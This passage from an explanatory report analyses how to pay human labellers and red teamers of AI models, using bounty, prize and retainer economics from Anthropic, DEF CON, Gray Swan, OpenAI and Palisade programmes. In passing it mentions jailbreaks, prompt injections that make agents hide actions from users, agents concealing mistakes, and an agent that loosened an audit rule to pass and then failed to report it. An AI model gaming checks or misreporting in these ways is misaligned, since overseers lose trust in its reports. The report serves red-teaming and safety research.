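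Dividing the work adds $183,000 to the cost, or $18.30 per pair. If a vendor keeps a third of what the laboratory pays for people's work, the added cost rises to about $27 per pair. If a pilot shows that annotators can safely skip the facts the AI is confident about, and this cuts their time from 12 minutes to 8, the laboratory saves about $33,000 in wages.

With only $50,000, the laboratory could get about 2,100 pairs this way instead of 10,000. Whether that is worthwhile depends on p, the share of pairs in which the label favors the more accurate answer. If mistakes are random, the information in a label is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)², which is zero when annotators are guessing. The new labels cost 4.7 times as much, so if p is 60% under the old contract, dividing the work is worth the cost once it raises p to about 72%. The threshold is lower if the mistakes aren't random and most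 annotators prefer the tidier plan, since buying more of the cheaper labels would only repeat the same mistake.

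## Writing contracts for red teaming

An annotator who compares answers delivers a label for every pair, but a red teamer can search carefully for a week and find no failures to report. The buyer therefore has to decide whether to pay for the search or for the failures found.

| Form of payment | What earns money | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage or retainer (a fixed fee for someone's time over weeks or months) | Time spent searching | Working slowly |
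| Payment per session | A finished conversation, harmful or not | Short conversations and reused text |
| Payment per accepted finding | A report that meets the buyer's rules | Findings that are quick to make and easy to confirm |
| Prize | A better result than other entrants | Many quick successes if the organizer counts them, or one striking example if a panel chooses |

### Why quick findings earn more

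Suppose a company pays $100 for each accepted finding about an AI agent that helps students prepare for exams. One red teamer looks for single replies that are plainly harmful, such as advice to study for four nights without sleep. Each report takes 20 minutes and judges accept half, so the red teamer earns $150 an hour.

A second red teamer looks for deception by following the agent through several simulated weeks of a task to see whether it hides an early mistake. This person earns $1.67 an hour, because each report takes six hours and judges accept only a tenth of them. The acceptance rate is low because judges often can't tell whether the agent concealed the mistake or never noticed it.

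hourly earnings = bounty × chance of acceptance / hours per report

The second red teamer would need a bounty of $9,000 to match the first's $150 an hour. The slow reports take 18 times as long and are a fifth as likely to be accepted, so the bounty has to be 90 times as high.

Even then, the second red teamer has a 35% chance of spending 60 hours on ten reports and earning nothing. A $9,000 bounty also attracts weak reports. If someone can write a plausible but baseless report in 20 minutes and judges wrongly accept one in a hundred, they earn an average of $270 an hour. Before raising the bounty, the company needs accurate judges or a limit on how many reports each person can submit.

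Rare harms pose a similar problem. If an agent deceives users in one conversation out of 1,000, a red teamer needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the agent has a million conversations a day, it would deceive users in about 1,000 of them.

Bounty rules often favor failures that are easy to reproduce. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. Attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A general tendency to mislead users is unlikely to have such a fix.

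Google's AI bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report them through its products instead, because it considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content.

These exclusions are understandable, because ambiguous harms take a lot of work to judge. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) found only five bounty programs for bias in AI systems. The obstacles it lists include the work of validating claims and the difficulty of defining bias clearly without excluding cases nobody has thought of.

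### Paying by the session at Anthropic

In an early large red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, pay didn't depend on success. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 US workers tried to make AI models behave badly. Most came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Seventeen came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

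Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19 an hour. Someone who finished a set in ten minutes would have earned at least $45 an hour. Some workers reused a template and changed only a word or two each time, which the researchers attribute to the incentives on Mechanical Turk. They didn't report how common this was or whether the hourly workers did it less. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

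In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, nonviolent unethical behavior such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Most conversations lasted no more than four turns, so they were unlikely to reveal deception across a long task. No one tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that worked but were missing from the workers' data.

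Even these short conversations were hard to judge. Reviewers rated the attacks' success on a five-point scale, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A bounty based on one reviewer's verdict would therefore have depended partly on which reviewer judged the attack.

### The DEF CON exercises

AI Village, a community that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference, organized a public exercise in 2023 with more than 2,200 participants, who looked for single examples of a model behaving poorly. For 2024, AI Village asked for "real model evaluations" instead. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, participants now had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

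The 2024 exercise tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A report earned money if it showed that the model's documentation needed to change. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

After half a day, the GRT2 organizers raised the main bounty from $50 to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that violated the documentation, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and they submitted so many that the judges had stopped paying for single examples of them by the end of the first day.

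The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks, but he went on to demonstrate more general failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without the early $50 payments, so small bounties can be useful for beginners if the organizer limits them.

Most reports were still about getting around safety filters. But one participant with a background in policy showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The judges changed the documentation to rule out that use.

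### Prizes for the most successes or the best example

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that awarded prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which contestants also had to get the agent to hide its actions from the user.

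Other contests have used human judges to pick the best entries. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) collected examples for Palisade Research, a nonprofit, of agents pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI's contest in August 2025 split its prize money equally among ten teams, according to Turkmenportal, a news site. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) gives the number of participants and entries.

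| Contest | Prize money | Participation | Result | How judges decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 people | 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts | AI judges, with human appeals |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $500,000 | Over 5,900 people, more than 600 entries | 10 winning teams | Expert panel |
| Palisade, August–September 2025 | $3,750 | 295 submissions | 9 winners | AI screening, then people |
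| Gray Swan, reported March 2026 | $40,000 | 464 people | 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts | Software and AI judges, after one turn by the agent |

The first Gray Swan contest paid an average of $2.77 per success, too little to justify spending six hours on one finding. Each winning team in OpenAI's contest got $50,000, but prizes averaged only about $830 per entry, shared by up to five people, so a team that searched for a long time still risked earning nothing.

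According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI specifically invited entries on deception and hidden motivations, and its judges considered severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Each team could submit only one entry, so teams had no reason to produce many small findings.

Palisade's results show that judges can sometimes confirm deception over several steps. In one winning entry, an agent loosened the definition of a suspicious transaction to pass an audit and didn't mention this when questioned afterward. Entrants had to package the whole test environment so that judges could rerun it, which made such behavior much easier to verify.

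But the judges also wanted stories that would spread widely, threats nonexperts could easily grasp, and explanations of two or three sentences, so a slow deception that takes ten pages to explain would probably have lost.

None of these programs assigned different kinds of pay at random, so their results can't show how much pay affected what people found. Participants may have preferred quick attacks however they were paid. The reused templates at Anthropic and the rush for $50 bounties at DEF CON are the clearest signs that pay mattered.

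### How many findings are really different

A company that counts successful attacks can greatly overestimate how much it has learned. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of attacks with nearly identical text that worked on at least five different tasks and two models, so one idea could produce many successes on a leaderboard.

Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of attacks aimed at the same model and task before counting, but a copy with one letter changed would still count again. Successes also grew roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. The total therefore did not show whether people were still finding new weaknesses or reusing old ones.

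Repeats can still be useful, because an attack that works on many tasks may reveal a more serious weakness than one that works once. A company can pay once for the weakness, plus a bonus for showing how widely it applies, instead of paying for each variation.

Software bounty programs are now receiving a similar flood of reports. Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, reports that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, split its bounty program into public and private parts. AI tools make reports easier to produce but not necessarily easier to judge.

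### Paying for novelty, coverage and severity

The simplest way to discourage repeats is not to pay for them. Google (2023) gives no reward for issues it already knows about. If the company in the first example pays $100 for a new kind of failure and $10 for each repeat, someone who submits only quick repeats earns $15 an hour instead of $150. But someone searching for deception still earns only $1.67 an hour, so paying for novelty doesn't make slow work worthwhile.

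Red teamers also can't tell whether a finding is new unless they know what the company has already seen. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing successful reports as examples. For dangerous failures, the company could share a list only with people it has vetted.

Rewarding only the first success is riskier for red teamers. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all five of its biological safety questions. If 20 equally capable people would all succeed eventually, each would earn an average of $1,250. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the program permanent, with smaller awards possible for partial successes.

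A buyer can encourage coverage of neglected areas by paying more for them. Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* describe time-limited bonuses for particular products, such as an extra 50% on top of a $1,000 reward. Gray Swan released new scenarios every week in its $300,000 contest in the fall of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Such methods can direct people toward new targets, but a 50% bonus would raise the pay for finding deception only from $1.67 to $2.50 an hour.

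Bounties that rise with severity come closer to the necessary amounts. GitHub (2026) pays invited researchers $1,000 for a minor software flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI's base reward for exceptional critical flaws in its software goes up to $100,000, and that bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports and offers loyalty bonuses.

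A failure's severity doesn't always reflect how long it takes to find. Someone may find a catastrophic failure in five minutes but need weeks to establish a moderate deception. An organizer that sets the tasks can also pay more for harder ones. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyzed a 2025 contest in which about 98% of active participants completed the introductory task but only 34% solved the last one. A fixed reward per task would have made the last one a poor use of time for most people.

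### Retainers and assigned topics

For slow searches, paying for time can be cheaper than paying for findings. An accepted finding of deception takes 60 hours on average, so it costs $3,600 at $60 an hour. The bounty has to be $9,000 to match the $150 an hour that red teamers could earn from quick findings. A retainer with an assigned topic removes the option of pursuing quick findings instead, and it pays red teamers even if they are unlucky and find nothing.

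Assigned topics help fill gaps like the missing attacks on code in Anthropic's data, but they cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's reviewers often had to label attacks "Other". Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a planned list of topics with an open search. A company could leave a fifth of each red teamer's hours free for the open search.

Contests can help a company decide whom to hire. Gray Swan, for example, invites top performers to work on tests for clients. Its chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red team leading models because the work has become more technical. If skilled people are scarce, a company has good reason to offer them steady work.

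### Paying for a search that finds nothing

A careful search that finds nothing is valuable if the company knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an agent has a particular kind of failure. Finding nothing lowers that chance to 29% if a careful search would catch the failure 60% of the time, but only to 49% if an idle search would catch it 5% of the time.

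The company therefore needs a record of how the red teamer searched. Anthropic's workers wrote a short plan before each attack, and the DEF CON system logged every prompt and output. McGregor and colleagues valued the log because it prevented participants from showing judges only the model's failures. Such a record can also show which situations a red teamer tried without success, how often they tried them, and why they stopped.

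Paying for effort gives people a reason to pretend to work. Logs alone won't prevent this, since a simple program can fill one with thousands of pointless prompts. The company can plant known failures in a test copy of the model and check whether red teamers find them, much as vendors hide gold questions among ordinary items.

Suppose the company plants five failures, and a careful red teamer has a 60% chance of finding each one, while an idle red teamer has a 5% chance. If the company pays only those who find at least two, careful red teamers get paid 91% of the time and idle ones 2%. The results also help the company estimate how much to trust a search that finds no real failures.

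Planted failures have to resemble the harms the company worries about. Someone who finds five rude replies hasn't shown that they would notice an agent covering up a mistake. Because about one careful person in eleven would miss the target by chance, the contract should allow a second test before the company withholds pay.

Anthropic's experience with reused templates isn't good evidence against paying for time. Most of its workers were paid by the set, so they earned more by finishing conversations quickly. Many also enjoyed the work and wanted to make AI less harmful. An hourly wage lets such people spend time on a suspicion that may lead nowhere.

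A company with $60,000 could combine these methods as follows:

| Part of the contract | Terms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search for deception in long tasks | Six people for 100 hours each at $60 an hour | $36,000 |
| Planting failures, reading logs and judging reports | Experts for 100 hours at $150 an hour | $15,000 |
| Open bounty | $100 for the first report of each new kind of failure, up to 60 | $6,000 |
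| Bonus for severe findings | $1,000 each, up to three | $3,000 |

At the acceptance rate and times in the first example, the six people would produce about ten accepted findings of deception. The $60,000 would pay for only six of them at $9,000 each, with $6,000 left for judges. If all the money went to $100 bounties, it would pay for 600 quick findings, many of which could be repeats.

The company also should not consider the number of findings when deciding whether to renew a retainer. If it did, the people it hired to look for slow deception would again have a reason to look for rude replies instead.
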